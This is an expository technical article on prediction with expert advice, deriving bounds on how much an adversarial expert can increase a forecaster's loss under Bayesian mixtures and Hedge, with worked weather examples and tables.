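# Bounding the influence of adversarial experts with multiplicative weights and Bayesian mixtures

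## Experts, weights and losses

Prediction with expert advice is a branch of learning theory that studies a forecaster who predicts a sequence of events one at a time, using several sources of predictions without knowing beforehand which are good. The forecaster gives each source a weight, combines their predictions in proportion to those weights, and shifts weight towards the sources with better records. The main theorems guarantee that the forecaster's total loss will be close to that of the best source, however events turn out and however badly the other sources behave.

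The theory calls every such source an expert, whether or not it has any expertise. An expert can be a meteorologist, a computer model, a rule such as "tomorrow will be like today", or one hypothesis among many in a statistical analysis. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi (2006), in *Prediction, Learning, and Games*, the field's standard textbook, even allow for a black box with unknown computing power and private information.

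### The prediction game

In each round of the game, the experts announce their predictions, and the forecaster hears them before announcing its own. Then the outcome appears, and the forecaster and every expert each take a loss, a number that is larger the worse the prediction was. Everyone's record is visible when the next round begins. Performance is measured only by total loss over all rounds.

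Classical statistics usually assumes that a stable random process generates the outcomes. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi instead let an opponent, the "environment", choose both the outcomes and the experts' advice. The environment may be a deterministic mechanism, a random one, or one that reacts to what the forecaster does.

### Two ways to count a loss

When predictions are probabilities, the usual measure is log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the predictor gave to the actual outcome. The loss is in bits if the logarithm is base 2 and in nats if it is natural. Giving the actual outcome a probability of 50% results in a loss of 1 bit, 90% in about 0.15 bits, 1% in about 6.6 bits, and 0% in an infinite loss.

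A predictor's total log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the whole sequence, because probabilities multiply over rounds and logarithms turn products into sums. Suppose two gamblers start with equal capital and bet all of it on every horse race, each splitting it among the horses according to their own probabilities. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi show that the ratio of their fortunes depends only on the probabilities they gave to the winners, because the bookmaker's odds cancel. A gambler whose total log loss is one bit higher than the other's therefore ends with half as much money. In data compression, one extra bit of total log loss adds about one bit to the file length.

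The drawback of log loss is that it has no upper bound. *Soft-Bayes* (2019), a paper on combining experts under log loss, points out that poor prediction in even a single round can cause a very large loss.

Other losses are bounded and can be rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The simplest example is counting mistakes (1 for wrong, 0 for right). Another is absolute loss, the distance between the predicted probability of an event and the 1 or 0 that records whether it happened. Bounded losses are natural when they measure real-world harm, such as spoiled stock or wasted fuel, and the most that one round could lose is known. The forecaster in Freund and Schapire's *A decision-theoretic generalization of on-line learning and an application to boosting* (1995) requires only that losses be bounded, so its options need not be predictions.

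### Weights and Bayes' rule

Each expert starts with a prior weight, the share of trust it has before any data. The weights sum to one. Write $w_{t,i}$ for the weight of expert $i$ at the start of round $t$, and $p_{t,i}(y)$ for the probability it gives to outcome $y$. The forecaster's own probability is the weighted average

$$p_t(y) = \sum_i w_{t,i}\, p_{t,i}(y).$$

Once the actual outcome $y_t$ is in, the forecaster updates every weight:

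$$w_{t+1,i} = w_{t,i} \cdot \frac{p_{t,i}(y_t)}{p_t(y_t)}.$$

This is Bayes' rule, and the new number is the expert's posterior weight. The update multiplies the expert's old weight by the probability the expert gave to what happened, divided by the probability the forecaster gave it. An expert therefore gains weight exactly when it gave the actual outcome a higher probability than the forecaster did. Forecasts built this way form a Bayesian mixture.

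An expert's log loss in bits is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to the outcome, so Bayes' rule halves its weight for each bit of loss and then rescales all the weights to sum to one. Multiplicative weights extends this to any loss by multiplying each weight by a factor that shrinks as the loss grows, then rescaling. The learning rate sets how sharply the factor shrinks, and Bayes' rule is the case of log loss with learning rate one.

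The weights need not represent anybody's beliefs. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi avoid the word "prior" for this reason, since nothing in their set-up requires that nature picked an expert at random. The arithmetic is the same whether or not the weights are beliefs. If two experts make identical predictions, the ratio between their weights stays constant, so a bad expert that copies a good one keeps its weight relative to the good one until it stops copying.

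### Three experts over three days

Suppose it rains on Monday, stays dry on Tuesday and rains on Wednesday. An expert called Steady gives 80% to the correct outcome every day. Coin always gives each outcome 50%. Sharp gives 99% to the correct outcome on Monday and Tuesday, but gives 99% to dry weather on Wednesday. All three start with a third of the trust. In the table, "prob." is the probability the expert gave to what happened.

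| | Prior weight | Mon. prob. | Weight after | Tue. prob. | Weight after | Wed. prob. | Weight after | Total log loss (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 0.333 | 0.80 | 0.349 | 0.80 | 0.342 | 0.80 | 0.792 | 0.97 |
| Coin | 0.333 | 0.50 | 0.218 | 0.50 | 0.134 | 0.50 | 0.193 | 3.00 |
| Sharp | 0.333 | 0.99 | 0.432 | 0.99 | 0.524 | 0.01 | 0.015 | 6.67 |
| Forecaster | | 0.763 | | 0.817 | | 0.346 | | 2.21 |

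On Monday the forecaster's probability of rain is the plain average of 0.80, 0.50 and 0.99, which is 0.763. Sharp's weight then grows by a factor of 0.99/0.763, to 0.432. After Tuesday Sharp holds more than half of the weight, because its forecasts have been the most accurate so far. On Wednesday the forecaster's probability of rain is 0.342 × 0.80 + 0.134 × 0.50 + 0.524 × 0.01, or 0.346. Its loss that day is 1.53 bits, out of a three-day total of 2.21, and Sharp's weight falls to 1.5%.

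The fall is so steep because log loss grows without limit as an expert becomes more confident in a wrong prediction. If the same predictions are scored with absolute loss, and a loss of 1 halves an expert's weight, Sharp enters Wednesday with 44% of the total weight and ends the day with 33%, about what it started with. This gentler rule takes away less weight after a mistake, but it also makes weight slower to build, so it isn't obvious from one example which rule a patient saboteur would prefer.

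### Regret, and why it needs no assumptions

Regret with respect to an expert is the forecaster's total loss minus the expert's. In the example, the regret is 1.25 bits with respect to Steady and −4.46 bits with respect to Sharp. Negative regret means the forecaster did better than the expert. A regret bound is an upper limit on regret, and useful bounds grow slowly with the number of experts.

The oldest argument of this kind shows how to prove such a ceiling without assuming anything about the weather or the experts' good faith. *The Weighted Majority Algorithm* (Littlestone and Warmuth, 1992) describes a forerunner of its method called the Halving Algorithm. Experts answer yes or no, and one of them is never wrong, but the forecaster doesn't know which. The forecaster follows the majority of the experts that have made no mistakes so far. Whenever the forecaster errs, at least half of the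 remaining experts were also wrong, and it drops them. With $N$ experts, this can happen at most $\log_2 N$ times, so a forecaster with 1,000 experts makes at most nine mistakes.

That argument does not depend on why the wrong experts were wrong. The other 999 could be broken thermometers, or they could be working together under a single adversary who has read the algorithm, and the algorithm would still make at most nine mistakes. Regret bounds for multiplicative weights don't depend on the cause of the errors either, because they are inequalities between sums that hold for every possible table of predictions and outcomes, including one chosen by an adversary. Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and colleagues, in *How to Use Expert Advice*, therefore make no assumption about how the bits to be predicted are generated. In *Robust Online Learning* (2026), the guarantee likewise covers any set of experts,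 including ones that change in response to an adversary.

One limit on the opponent's freedom applies when the forecaster picks an expert at random, with the weights as probabilities. The opponent must then fix the losses before it sees the draw. *Strategy-robust Online Learning in Contextual Pricing* (2025) includes this condition in its definition of the game. The condition doesn't apply to a forecaster that announces a weighted average, since it makes no random draw. In either case the opponent may see the weights, and Freund and Schapire explicitly let the adversary choose losses after looking at the forecaster's current mixture.

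A more serious limit is that regret compares totals only on the outcomes that occurred. If a bad forecast persuades a town not to raise its flood wall, the later floods count toward both the forecaster's total and the good expert's, so regret does not reflect that better advice would have prevented them. *Counterfactual Regret for Reflective Agents with Lean-Verified Guarantees* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this ordinary comparison from "policy regret", which compares how each procedure would have fared in the history that its own actions produced. Ordinary regret is the right measure when predictions do not influence what happens next, but it is incomplete when they do.

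Regret is also relative to the set of experts, so a forecaster that does about as well as the best expert still predicts badly if all the experts do. Low regret is useful only if the set contains an honest expert, meaning one whose predictions are good enough to follow. Steady is honest in this sense, although it will sometimes be wrong by chance.

Bayesian theory often makes a stronger assumption, realizability, which means that the true process generating the outcomes is among the hypotheses and has positive prior weight. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (Hutter, 2007) shows that under realizability the mixture's probabilities converge to the true ones, and decisions based on the mixture soon do about as well as decisions based on the truth, for any bounded loss. Regret bounds guarantee only performance close to that of the best expert present, but they hold even when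 every hypothesis is somewhat wrong, as is normal for weather or markets. Both guarantees hold even if some of the other hypotheses are harmful.

### Where the theory came from

The Bayesian approach goes back to Solomonoff's *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I* (1964), which treats all induction as the problem of continuing a long string of symbols. In one of Solomonoff's models, a string's prior probability depends on the lengths of the inputs that make a universal computer print it, so strings with short descriptions get higher prior probabilities. Hutter's paper develops the same idea.

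The other strand, which doesn't use probabilities, began with work on repeated games by James Hannan and David Blackwell in the 1950s. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi credit Littlestone and Warmuth, together with Vladimir Vovk, with introducing the expert setting around 1990. Instead of removing an expert after an error, as the Halving Algorithm does, Littlestone and Warmuth reduced its weight by a fixed factor. Their method doesn't need a perfect expert. If the best expert makes $m$ mistakes, the forecaster makes at most a constant times $(\log N + m)$. Vovk's aggregating algorithm extended the method to a wide range of losses. For those he called mixable, the forecaster's total loss can stay within a fixed amount of the best expert's, however long the game lasts. Log loss is mixable but absolute loss is not, as *Supermartingales in Prediction with Expert Advice* (2010) sets out.

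Freund and Schapire's Hedge extended the multiplicative rule to any bounded loss. They introduce it with the example of a gambler who keeps losing at the races and decides to divide his stakes among his friends according to how well each is doing. He wants to finish the season not far behind the luckiest friend. The example leaves out the possibility that one of the friends is working for the bookmaker.

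### The adversarial expert

An expert is adversarial when someone, or some process, chooses its predictions to harm the forecaster. In *Optimal Adversarial Policies in the Multiplicative Learning System With a Malicious Expert*, Etesami, Kiyavash and colleagues (2021) give the examples of users who file false film ratings to steer a recommendation system and a compromised sensor in a network. They write that the conventional theory assumes all experts are honest. The theory was intended for honest experts, but its proofs never use that assumption. When an expert is malicious, the useful measure is how much listening to it increases the forecaster's loss, rather than the forecaster's regret with respect to that expert.

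Their adversary knows the rule by which the forecaster updates weights, and it knows each outcome before predicting it. The weaker version, which they call offline, must commit to its whole list of lies and truths at the start. The online version sees the full history of predictions and outcomes and decides each round whether to lie. Bayraktar, Poor and Zhang (2020), in *Malicious Experts versus the multiplicative weights algorithm in online prediction*, study the online version, which can tell the truth while its weight is low and lie once its weight is high enough to make lying worthwhile. Etesami and colleagues offer a milder reading of the strong assumption that the adversary knows every outcome. In their reading, it attacks only on rounds where it happens to know the answer and copies the honest expert on all others to protect its credibility.

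Sharp behaved like such an expert. The forecaster's total loss over the three days was 2.21 bits with Sharp included, and would have been 1.65 bits with the trust split equally between Steady and Coin, so Sharp's net harm was 0.56 bits. Sharp added 1.05 bits to the loss on Wednesday, but it had to predict well to gain its weight, and those good predictions reduced the loss by 0.49 bits on Monday and Tuesday. How much harm could a cleverer adversary do by choosing its moment better, waiting longer, or lying more than once?

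## How a Bayesian mixture limits what one expert can do

Under log loss, an adversary that starts with a third of the trust can add at most 0.585 bits to the forecaster's total loss, however long it waits and however often it lies. Sharp already added 0.563 bits, so an adversary with that starting share could do hardly any more damage. This limit follows from the arithmetic of the weights, as do several others that are easy to confuse with it.

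### The bound on total loss

Let $P_i$ be the product of the probabilities that expert $i$ gave to the actual outcomes in rounds 1 to $T$, and let $P$ be the same product for the forecaster. Their total log losses are $L_i = -\ln P_i$ and $L = -\ln P$, in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

After $T$ rounds of Bayes' rule, an expert with prior weight $w_i$ has posterior weight

$$\frac{w_i P_i}{P}.$$

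The posterior weights sum to one, so $P = \sum_i w_i P_i$. No term in that sum is negative, so $P \ge w_i P_i$ for any expert one cares to pick. Taking minus the logarithm of both sides gives

$$L \le L_i + \ln\frac{1}{w_i}.$$

Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, gives this proof in one line and allows infinitely many experts. Hutter calls the inequality $P \ge w_i P_i$ "dominance" and considers it the most important property of the mixture. *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) gives the same derivation and explains that, in practice, if one model in the mixture predicts well, the mixture will too.

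The extra term does not grow with the number of rounds. With a thousand equally weighted experts, the forecaster is at most 6.9 nats behind the best one after any number of rounds. The experts also do not need a fixed method of prediction. *Competing with Gaussian linear experts* (2009) gives this as the main difference between the algorithm and ordinary Bayesian learning.

The inequality throws away every term of the sum except one. The formula for the posterior weight keeps them all, and it gives an equality:

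$$L - L_i = \ln\frac{\text{posterior weight of } i}{\text{prior weight of } i}.$$

Regret with respect to an expert is the logarithm of the factor by which its weight has grown. Steady's weight grew from 0.333 to 0.792 over the three days, a factor of 2.38. The base-2 logarithm of 2.38 is 1.25, the same regret in bits that we found by adding up the daily losses. Regret reaches its bound in the extreme case where the expert ends up with all the weight.

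### Whose weight sets the limit

People often misstate the theorem as saying that a bad hypothesis can do no more harm than the logarithm of one over its prior weight. That logarithm grows as the weight shrinks, so the misstated bound would allow a hypothesis with a weight of one millionth to do more harm than one with a weight of one half.

The summary conflates four different quantities. Suppose an adversary has a prior weight $w_a$ of 1%, an honest expert has a prior weight $w_g$ of 0.1%, and harmless but mediocre experts share the other 98.9%.

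| Question | Answer | In the example (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| How far behind the honest expert can the forecaster finish? | at most $\ln(1/w_g)$ | 6.91 |
| How much can the adversary's presence add to the forecaster's loss? | at most $\ln(1/(1-w_a))$ | 0.01 |
| How far ahead of the forecaster can the adversary finish? | at most $\ln(1/w_a)$ | 4.61 |
| How much more than the honest expert can the adversary lose before their weights are level? | $\ln(w_a/w_g)$ | 2.30 |

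The bound of 6.91 comes from applying the theorem to the honest expert, and it limits the combined effect of all the other experts. The forecaster reaches it only if every other expert gives probability zero to something that happens.

If the honest expert is always certain and always right, the cap also limits the number of bad forecasts. Each round in which the forecaster gives the actual outcome a probability of 50% or less adds at least one bit to its loss. With a prior weight of 0.1% on the honest expert, the cap is just under ten bits, so there can be at most nine such rounds, which is also the Halving Algorithm's guarantee with 1,000 experts. Hutter proves a finer bound, that the probabilities the forecaster gives to wrong outcomes sum to at most $\ln(1/w_g)$ over all rounds.

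Most of the 6.91 nats has nothing to do with the adversary, though. If $W_A$ is the total prior weight of all adversaries, the cap splits into two parts:

$$\ln\frac{1}{w_g} = \ln\frac{1}{1-W_A} + \ln\frac{1-W_A}{w_g}.$$

The last term is what the forecaster might lose without an adversary, while it learns which of the other experts is the good one. In the example, this term is 6.90 nats, and the adversary accounts for the remaining 0.01 nats.

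### What one adversary adds

Net damage is the forecaster's total loss with the adversary included, minus its total loss with the adversary left out. Leaving the adversary out means scaling up the other experts' prior weights until they sum to one. Both totals use the same outcomes and the same predictions from the other experts.

Write $Q$ for the probability that this smaller mixture gives to the whole sequence. The full mixture gives

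$$P = w_a P_a + (1-w_a)\,Q.$$

Now let $\pi_T$ be the adversary's posterior weight after $T$ rounds. Everyone else together holds $1-\pi_T$, which equals $(1-w_a)Q/P$. Net damage is $\ln(Q/P)$, so rearranging gives

$$\text{net damage} = \ln\frac{1-\pi_T}{1-w_a}.$$

This identity holds exactly after every round of every game. The adversary's posterior weight cannot fall below zero, so net damage cannot exceed $\ln(1/(1-w_a))$. Sharp's weight fell from 1/3 to 0.015, so its net damage was $\log_2(0.985/0.667)$, or 0.563 bits, which is below the cap of $\log_2 1.5$, or 0.585 bits.

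| Adversary's prior weight | Most net damage possible (nats) | $\ln(1/w_a)$, the common summary (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.99 | 4.61 | 0.01 |

The common summary lists the values in the correct column in reverse order. The two agree only when the adversary has exactly half of the trust, so an example with two equally weighted hypotheses doesn't expose the mistake, which may be why it persists. For small weights, the true cap is roughly the weight itself, so an adversary with a millionth of the trust can add at most about a millionth of a nat.

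By the identity, net damage depends only on the adversary's initial and current weights, not on the number or order of its lies. An adversary that ends with the weight it began with has done no net damage, and one that ends with more has improved the forecasts. The forecaster can therefore calculate the net damage so far from the weights alone, without knowing which predictions were lies or whether the expert is adversarial.

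Log loss has no upper limit, but a Bayesian mixture limits how much an adversarial expert can add to the forecaster's loss in one round. The worst the adversary can do is give probability zero to the outcome that occurs, which makes its own loss infinite. The forecaster's probability is a weighted average, so the other experts still contribute their share. If the adversary holds half of the weight, the forecaster's probability is half of what the others would have given, which adds exactly one bit to its loss.

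A comment under *Does Solomonoff always win*, an online discussion of prediction games, explains the same idea in words. It divides the hypotheses into a simple, harmless class and everything else. The extra loss from everything else must stay finite because the damage falls off fast enough relative to the harmless class's posterior weight.

### Savings first, harm later

The identity also holds between any two dates. If the adversary now has weight $\pi$, it can add at most $\ln(1/(1-\pi))$ to the forecaster's loss from now on, whatever its prior weight was. An adversary that starts at 1% and climbs to 99% can then add up to 4.61 nats, about 460 times the cap on its net damage over the whole game.

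These two facts are consistent because the climb itself lowers the forecaster's loss. The predictions that earn an expert weight are also part of the forecaster's average, so they improve the forecast too. For an adversary with a prior weight of 1%:

| Weight reached | Loss saved on the way up (nats) | Most it can cost afterwards (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| 0.9 | 2.29 | 2.30 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 4.61 |
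| 0.999 | 6.90 | 6.91 |

The two columns always differ by 0.01. The adversary's accurate predictions lower the mixture's loss and its misleading ones raise it, but the total increase can exceed the total decrease by at most $\ln(1/(1-w_a))$. Sharp lowered the loss by 0.49 bits on Monday and Tuesday and raised it by 1.05 on Wednesday.

An expert that repeats the forecaster's own forecast keeps exactly the same weight, because Bayes' rule then multiplies its weight by one. An adversary that has built up trust can therefore do this for years and still have all its weight when it chooses to act.

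An adversarial expert can gain less influence when the honest experts predict well, because it has less room to improve on their predictions. Suppose Sharp starts with the same weight as a single rival and gives 99% to the correct outcome ten times in a row. If the rival is Coin, which always gives 50%, Sharp ends with 99.9% of the weight and can then add up to 6.8 nats to the mixture's loss. If the rival is Steady, which gives the correct outcome 80% every time, Sharp reaches only 89% of the weight and can add up to 2.2 nats.

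If the honest expert's probabilities are the true ones and the adversary knows nothing more about the outcomes, no strategy lets the adversary reliably gain weight relative to the honest expert. By Ville's inequality, the chance that its relative weight ever grows a hundredfold is at most 1%. To gain weight reliably, the adversary needs information that the honest expert lacks. The adversary that Etesami and colleagues study has such information because it knows every outcome in advance.

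Bounding the total loss treats a nat gained in March as making up for a nat lost in June. That is reasonable for daily rain forecasts, but not if one decision matters far more than all the others, since the adversary can cause all the loss the bound allows on that one decision. Hutter notes that bounds on the total "give no guarantee on the next instance".

### Weight as wealth

*Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, 2012) shows that the mixture behaves exactly like a betting market in which the traders follow the Kelly criterion, their wealth adds up to 1, and the market takes no cut. Under the Kelly criterion, a gambler stakes the share of wealth that maximises the expected logarithm of future wealth.

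Under these rules, the price at which all bets balance is the average of the traders' probabilities, weighted by their wealth. Once the outcome is known, each trader's wealth changes by the factor given by Bayes' rule. Each trader's wealth therefore acts as its posterior weight, which makes the market price the mixture's forecast.

The loss bound follows with little algebra, because a trader who starts with $w_i$ ends with $w_i e^{L-L_i}$, which cannot exceed the total money in the market. Beygelzimer and colleagues point out that the bound holds for every sequence of predictions and outcomes, including adversarial ones.

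In money terms, the other traders together start with $1-w_a$ and end with $1-\pi_T$, so net damage is the logarithm of the factor by which their combined wealth has grown. An adversary pushes the price away from what the others believe by offering them bets, and the forecast suffers only when the others win those bets. The damage stops growing when the adversary has no money left to lose.

In the paper's simulation, a hundred traders with equal wealth and randomly chosen beliefs bet 150 times on an event whose true probability was 50%. No trader changed its belief, yet the price closely followed the observed frequency of the event, because money moved from the inaccurate traders to the accurate ones. In one run, the event happened in 10 of the first 15 rounds, and by then wealth was concentrated among traders who believed the probability was near two thirds. The distribution of wealth almost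 exactly matched the one Bayes' rule gives when every probability is equally likely beforehand.

Some gamblers stake only a fixed fraction of the Kelly amount, to be safe. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that such a trader acts like a full Kelly bettor whose belief has moved part of the way towards the market price. When all the traders in a simulation staked a fifth of the Kelly amount, wealth stayed much more evenly spread after 150 rounds. An adversary can use the same method by mixing its lie with the current forecast. It then loses less weight with each lie and does less damage, and the identity still relates the weight lost to the damage done.

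The market model assumes that traders ignore how their own bets move the price, whereas a saboteur would focus mainly on that effect. The model may therefore predict a saboteur's behavior poorly, but the bounds still hold for whatever probabilities the saboteur bets on, as long as the size of its bets follows the rule.

### How much trust an adversary can earn

By the theorem, the adversary's cumulative log loss can be at most $\ln(1/w_a)$ lower than the forecaster's, where $w_a$ is the adversary's prior weight. The adversary's weight can't exceed 1, so if it starts at 1%, it can grow by a factor of at most 100.

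$\ln(1/w_a)$ is also roughly how far, in nats, an adversary with prior weight $w_a$ must out-predict the forecaster before it holds almost all the weight. For a prior weight of one in a million, this is nearly 13.8 nats, or 20 bits. A low prior weight therefore makes a takeover harder, but it doesn't limit the loss the adversary can cause afterwards. In the table of savings, an adversary that started at 1% could add 6.91 nats to the forecaster's loss after reaching 99.9%, well above $\ln 100 = 4.61$.

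Against one particular honest expert, only the ratio of the two weights counts. After $T$ rounds it is

$$\frac{w_a P_a}{w_g P_g} = \frac{w_a}{w_g}\, e^{\,L_g - L_a},$$

and everyone else has dropped out of the formula. An adversary that starts with more weight than the honest expert can therefore lose $\ln(w_a/w_g)$ more than the honest expert before their weights are level. If it starts with less, the number is negative, and the adversary has to out-predict the honest expert by that much to catch up.

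Suppose the adversary starts with a thousand times the honest expert's weight, an advantage of 6.91 nats in log weight. (Whether adversarial hypotheses could have such an advantage in a given prior is disputed.) If the honest expert assigns 80% probability to each actual outcome and the adversary assigns 20%, the honest expert has more weight after five rounds. If the adversary instead assigns 76%, it keeps the larger weight for about 135 rounds.

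With only these two experts in the mixture, the forecaster can finish at most $\ln 1001$, or 6.91 nats, behind the honest one. When the two weights become equal, the forecaster is already 6.22 nats behind and can fall at most 0.69 nats further behind, so most of the damage is done before the honest expert takes the lead.

### Many small adversaries

The derivation of net damage also holds for a group of experts, with $w_a$ as the group's total prior weight and $\pi_T$ as its total posterior weight. An adversary therefore can't escape the cap by splitting its weight among many low-weight experts. A thousand adversaries who together hold half of the prior weight can do at most 0.69 nats of net damage in total, the same as one adversary who holds that half alone.

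An old confidence trick shows how this works. Suppose 1,024 adversaries share half of the weight and Coin has the other half. Each adversary predicts a different sequence of ten coin tosses with complete certainty. After ten tosses, 1,023 of them have been wrong and have no weight left. The one survivor has a perfect record, which would impress anyone who saw only that adversary. It now holds half of the mixture's weight, exactly what the group began with, because its tiny prior weight already accounted for the 1,023 that would fail. The adversaries have done no net damage so far.

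Splitting one adversary into many defeats an auditor who checks the experts one at a time. Suppose 9,900 adversaries each have a weight of 0.0001, for a total of 99%. Removing any one would reduce the forecaster's loss by at most 0.0001 nats, because the other 9,899 would remain. These individual caps add up to only 0.99 nats, but the whole group can increase the loss by up to 4.61 nats. Caps on single adversaries always add up to less than the cap on the group, so a forecaster has to estimate the adversaries' combined weight to limit the harm from collusion.

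An adversary also gains by splitting into many accounts if every newcomer receives the same weight as everyone else. Registering a million accounts against one honest expert lowers $w_g$ to about a millionth and raises the honest expert's cap to 13.8 nats. The cap grows only logarithmically, by one bit each time the number of accounts doubles, but registering accounts may cost almost nothing. The Influence Limiter, a scheme for recommender systems, therefore gives newcomers very little influence until they have earned it.

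The prior weights of honest experts also add up. If a group of them has total prior weight $W_G$, the forecaster's loss is at most that of the group's worst member plus $\ln(1/W_G)$. The proof is the same as for one expert, but keeps the whole group's terms in the sum. A thousand slightly different versions of a good model thus count almost as one expert with their combined weight. *The Universality Lens* (Feder, Urbanke and Fogel, 2025) uses this effect to explain why models with far more parameters than data can still learn well. In its analysis, regret depends much more on the combined weight of all hypotheses close to the truth than on the total number of hypotheses. So the ratio to estimate in practice is the total weight of the adversaries over the total weight of all experts good enough to follow.

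### When no expert is good

All of these limits are relative to the experts in the pool, and the pool may not contain a good one.

Vituri and Feder (2026), in *Misspecified Universal Learning*, study this case under log loss, with a true process that may lie outside the set of hypotheses. They define regret as the forecaster's expected shortfall relative to the truth, minus the shortfall of the best hypothesis in the set. They find that the worst-case regret is about the same as when the truth is in the set, so a missing truth adds little to the loss from having to learn which hypothesis is best. But this regret excludes the best hypothesis's own shortfall, which recurs every round if the mismatch persists, however much data the forecaster collects.

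Suppose a hostile environment always produces an outcome to which the forecaster gave a probability of at most 50%. The forecaster then loses at least $T$ bits in $T$ rounds. By the theorem, each expert in the mixture must have lost at least $T - \log_2(1/w_i)$ bits, so the environment can cause the mixture a large loss only by causing every expert in it a large loss. Sterkenburg uses a sequence of such outcomes, in an argument that goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam, to show that no computable forecaster can keep up with every computable expert. If the forecaster's rule is computable, then so is the sequence, and a computable expert outside the mixture predicts it with certainty and loses nothing.

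An adversary can gain weight by predicting well in rounds where the other experts do badly, and after enough such rounds the forecaster follows it almost completely. Net damage is then correctly negative, because the forecaster has done better with the adversary than it would have without it. But the other experts are poor and have almost no weight left, so the forecaster has little protection if the adversary starts to predict badly.

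An adversary can gain influence without predicting well on every question. *Predicting HCH using expert advice*, a post about predicting a person's answers to questions, starts from a guarantee that assumes one expert is correct. That assumption may fail because real predictors have limited computing power. An adversarial predictor could concentrate its computation on some of the questions and answer those very well. If those are the questions used to judge reliability, the scheme filters out the other predictors. The same can happen in a mixture, where the weights reflect accuracy on the questions asked so far.

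The theorem limits log loss, but it doesn't limit how often the forecaster is wrong when it has to answer yes or no. In *Suboptimal behavior of Bayes and MDL in classification under misspecification*, Grünwald and Langford (2007) construct a classification problem in which the true process is outside the model and Bayesian inference never reaches the lowest achievable error rate, however much data it sees.

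*Does Solomonoff always win* gives a simpler example. A player predicts each bit, winning a dollar if right and losing a dollar if wrong. The player picks whichever bit a Bayesian mixture considers more likely, and the environment always produces the other one, so the player loses every round. Either always picking 0 or always picking 1 would be right at least half of the time, so the player's regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds. Under log loss, however, the mixture's probabilities move towards 50% on the same sequence, and its total loss is only a fixed amount higher than that of an expert that assigns 50% every time.

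The trouble in the guessing game arises because the forecaster has to turn a probability of 50.1% into an outright bet. In *Hutter's decision-theoretic argument for Solomonoff induction* (Aram and Hutter, 2022), a mailing-list exchange, Hutter advises that a forecaster who assumes nothing about the sequence can keep using Bayesian mixtures under log loss, but needs another way to combine the experts under other losses.

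## Multiplicative weights against a malicious expert

When losses run from 0 to 1, the usual way to combine experts is Hedge, a multiplicative weights rule that Freund and Schapire introduced. Each round, Hedge multiplies an expert's weight by $e^{-\eta\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the expert's loss in that round and $\eta$ is the learning rate. A mistake, meaning a loss of 1, multiplies the weight by the penalty factor $\beta = e^{-\eta}$, so $\beta$ is another way to state the learning rate. If $\beta = 0.5$, each mistake halves the weight.

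Under log loss, an adversary whose weight returns to its starting value has done no net damage. But under Hedge, an adversary can leave the forecaster slightly worse off each time its weight falls and recovers, and it can repeat this for as long as the game lasts.

### The Hedge bound

For any expert $i$ with prior weight $w_i$, the forecaster's total loss after $T$ rounds satisfies

$$L \le L_i + \frac{\ln(1/w_i)}{\eta} + \frac{\eta T}{8}.$$

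Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi prove this for equal prior weights by following the total weight of all experts, leaving out the rescaling. The same proof works for any prior weights. The total starts at 1, and after $T$ rounds it is

$$W = \sum_i w_i e^{-\eta L_i}.$$

As in the proof of the log-loss bound, keeping only one term of the sum gives $W \ge w_i e^{-\eta L_i}$.

The other half of the proof shows that $W$ shrinks whenever the forecaster loses. Each round multiplies $W$ by the weighted average of $e^{-\eta\ell}$ over the experts. By Hoeffding's lemma, this average is at most $e^{-\eta\bar\ell + \eta^2/8}$, where $\bar\ell$ is the experts' weighted average loss. If the loss is convex, as absolute loss is, the loss of an averaged prediction is at most the average of the individual losses, so the forecaster's own loss is at most $\bar\ell$. Over $T$ rounds, this gives $W \le e^{-\eta L + \eta^2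 T/8}$. Combining the two limits on $W$, taking logarithms and dividing by $\eta$ gives the bound.

The term $\eta T/8$ comes from Hoeffding's inequality. Under log loss with a learning rate of one, the weighted average of $e^{-\ell}$ is exactly the probability that the forecaster gave to the outcome. That step of the proof is then an equality, and the bound stays constant as $T$ grows.

A higher learning rate makes the first extra term smaller and the second one larger. With $N$ equally weighted experts, the best compromise is $\eta = \sqrt{8\ln N/T}$, which gives

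$$\text{regret} \le \sqrt{\tfrac{T}{2}\ln N}.$$

For 1,000 experts and 10,000 rounds, the learning rate is about 0.074 and the regret is at most about 186. The corresponding limit under log loss is 6.9 nats after any number of rounds. Regret under Hedge can keep growing, but the average per round falls. It is at most 0.019 after 10,000 rounds and, if the forecaster tunes the learning rate to the longer game, at most 0.002 after a million.

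Most of that regret can arise without any adversary. Suppose the outcomes are fair coin tosses and all 1,000 experts guess at random. Any forecaster will be wrong in 5,000 of the 10,000 rounds on average, but the luckiest expert will probably make about 160 fewer mistakes than that.

### When the length of the game is unknown

The best fixed learning rate depends on $T$, which the forecaster may not know. The forecaster can instead run Hedge over successively longer periods, restarting with equal weights and setting the rate for each period's length, or lower the rate gradually. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi analyse a rate of $\sqrt{8\ln N/t}$ in round $t$. *On Theorem 2.3 in "Prediction, Learning, and Games" by Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi* (Chernov, 2010) gives a short proof with a better constant, using $\sqrt{4\ln N/t}$.

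| Method | Limit on regret | 1,000 experts, 10,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rate, length known | $\sqrt{(T/2)\ln N}$ | 186 |
| Falling rate, Chernov's version | $\sqrt{T\ln N}$ | 263 |
| Falling rate, textbook version | $2\sqrt{(T/2)\ln N} + \sqrt{(\ln N)/8}$ | 373 |
| Restarts | $3.41\sqrt{(T/2)\ln N}$ | 635 |

All four bounds grow with the square root of the number of rounds $T$, so not knowing $T$ in advance increases the bound by only a constant factor. Keeping the learning rate $\eta$ fixed as $T$ grows gives a worse bound, because the term $\eta T/8$ grows linearly in $T$.

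### An honest expert that keeps making mistakes

Freund and Schapire prove a different bound for a fixed penalty factor. If the honest expert has prior weight $w$ and total loss $L^*$, then

$$L \le \frac{L^*\ln(1/\beta) + \ln(1/w)}{1-\beta}.$$

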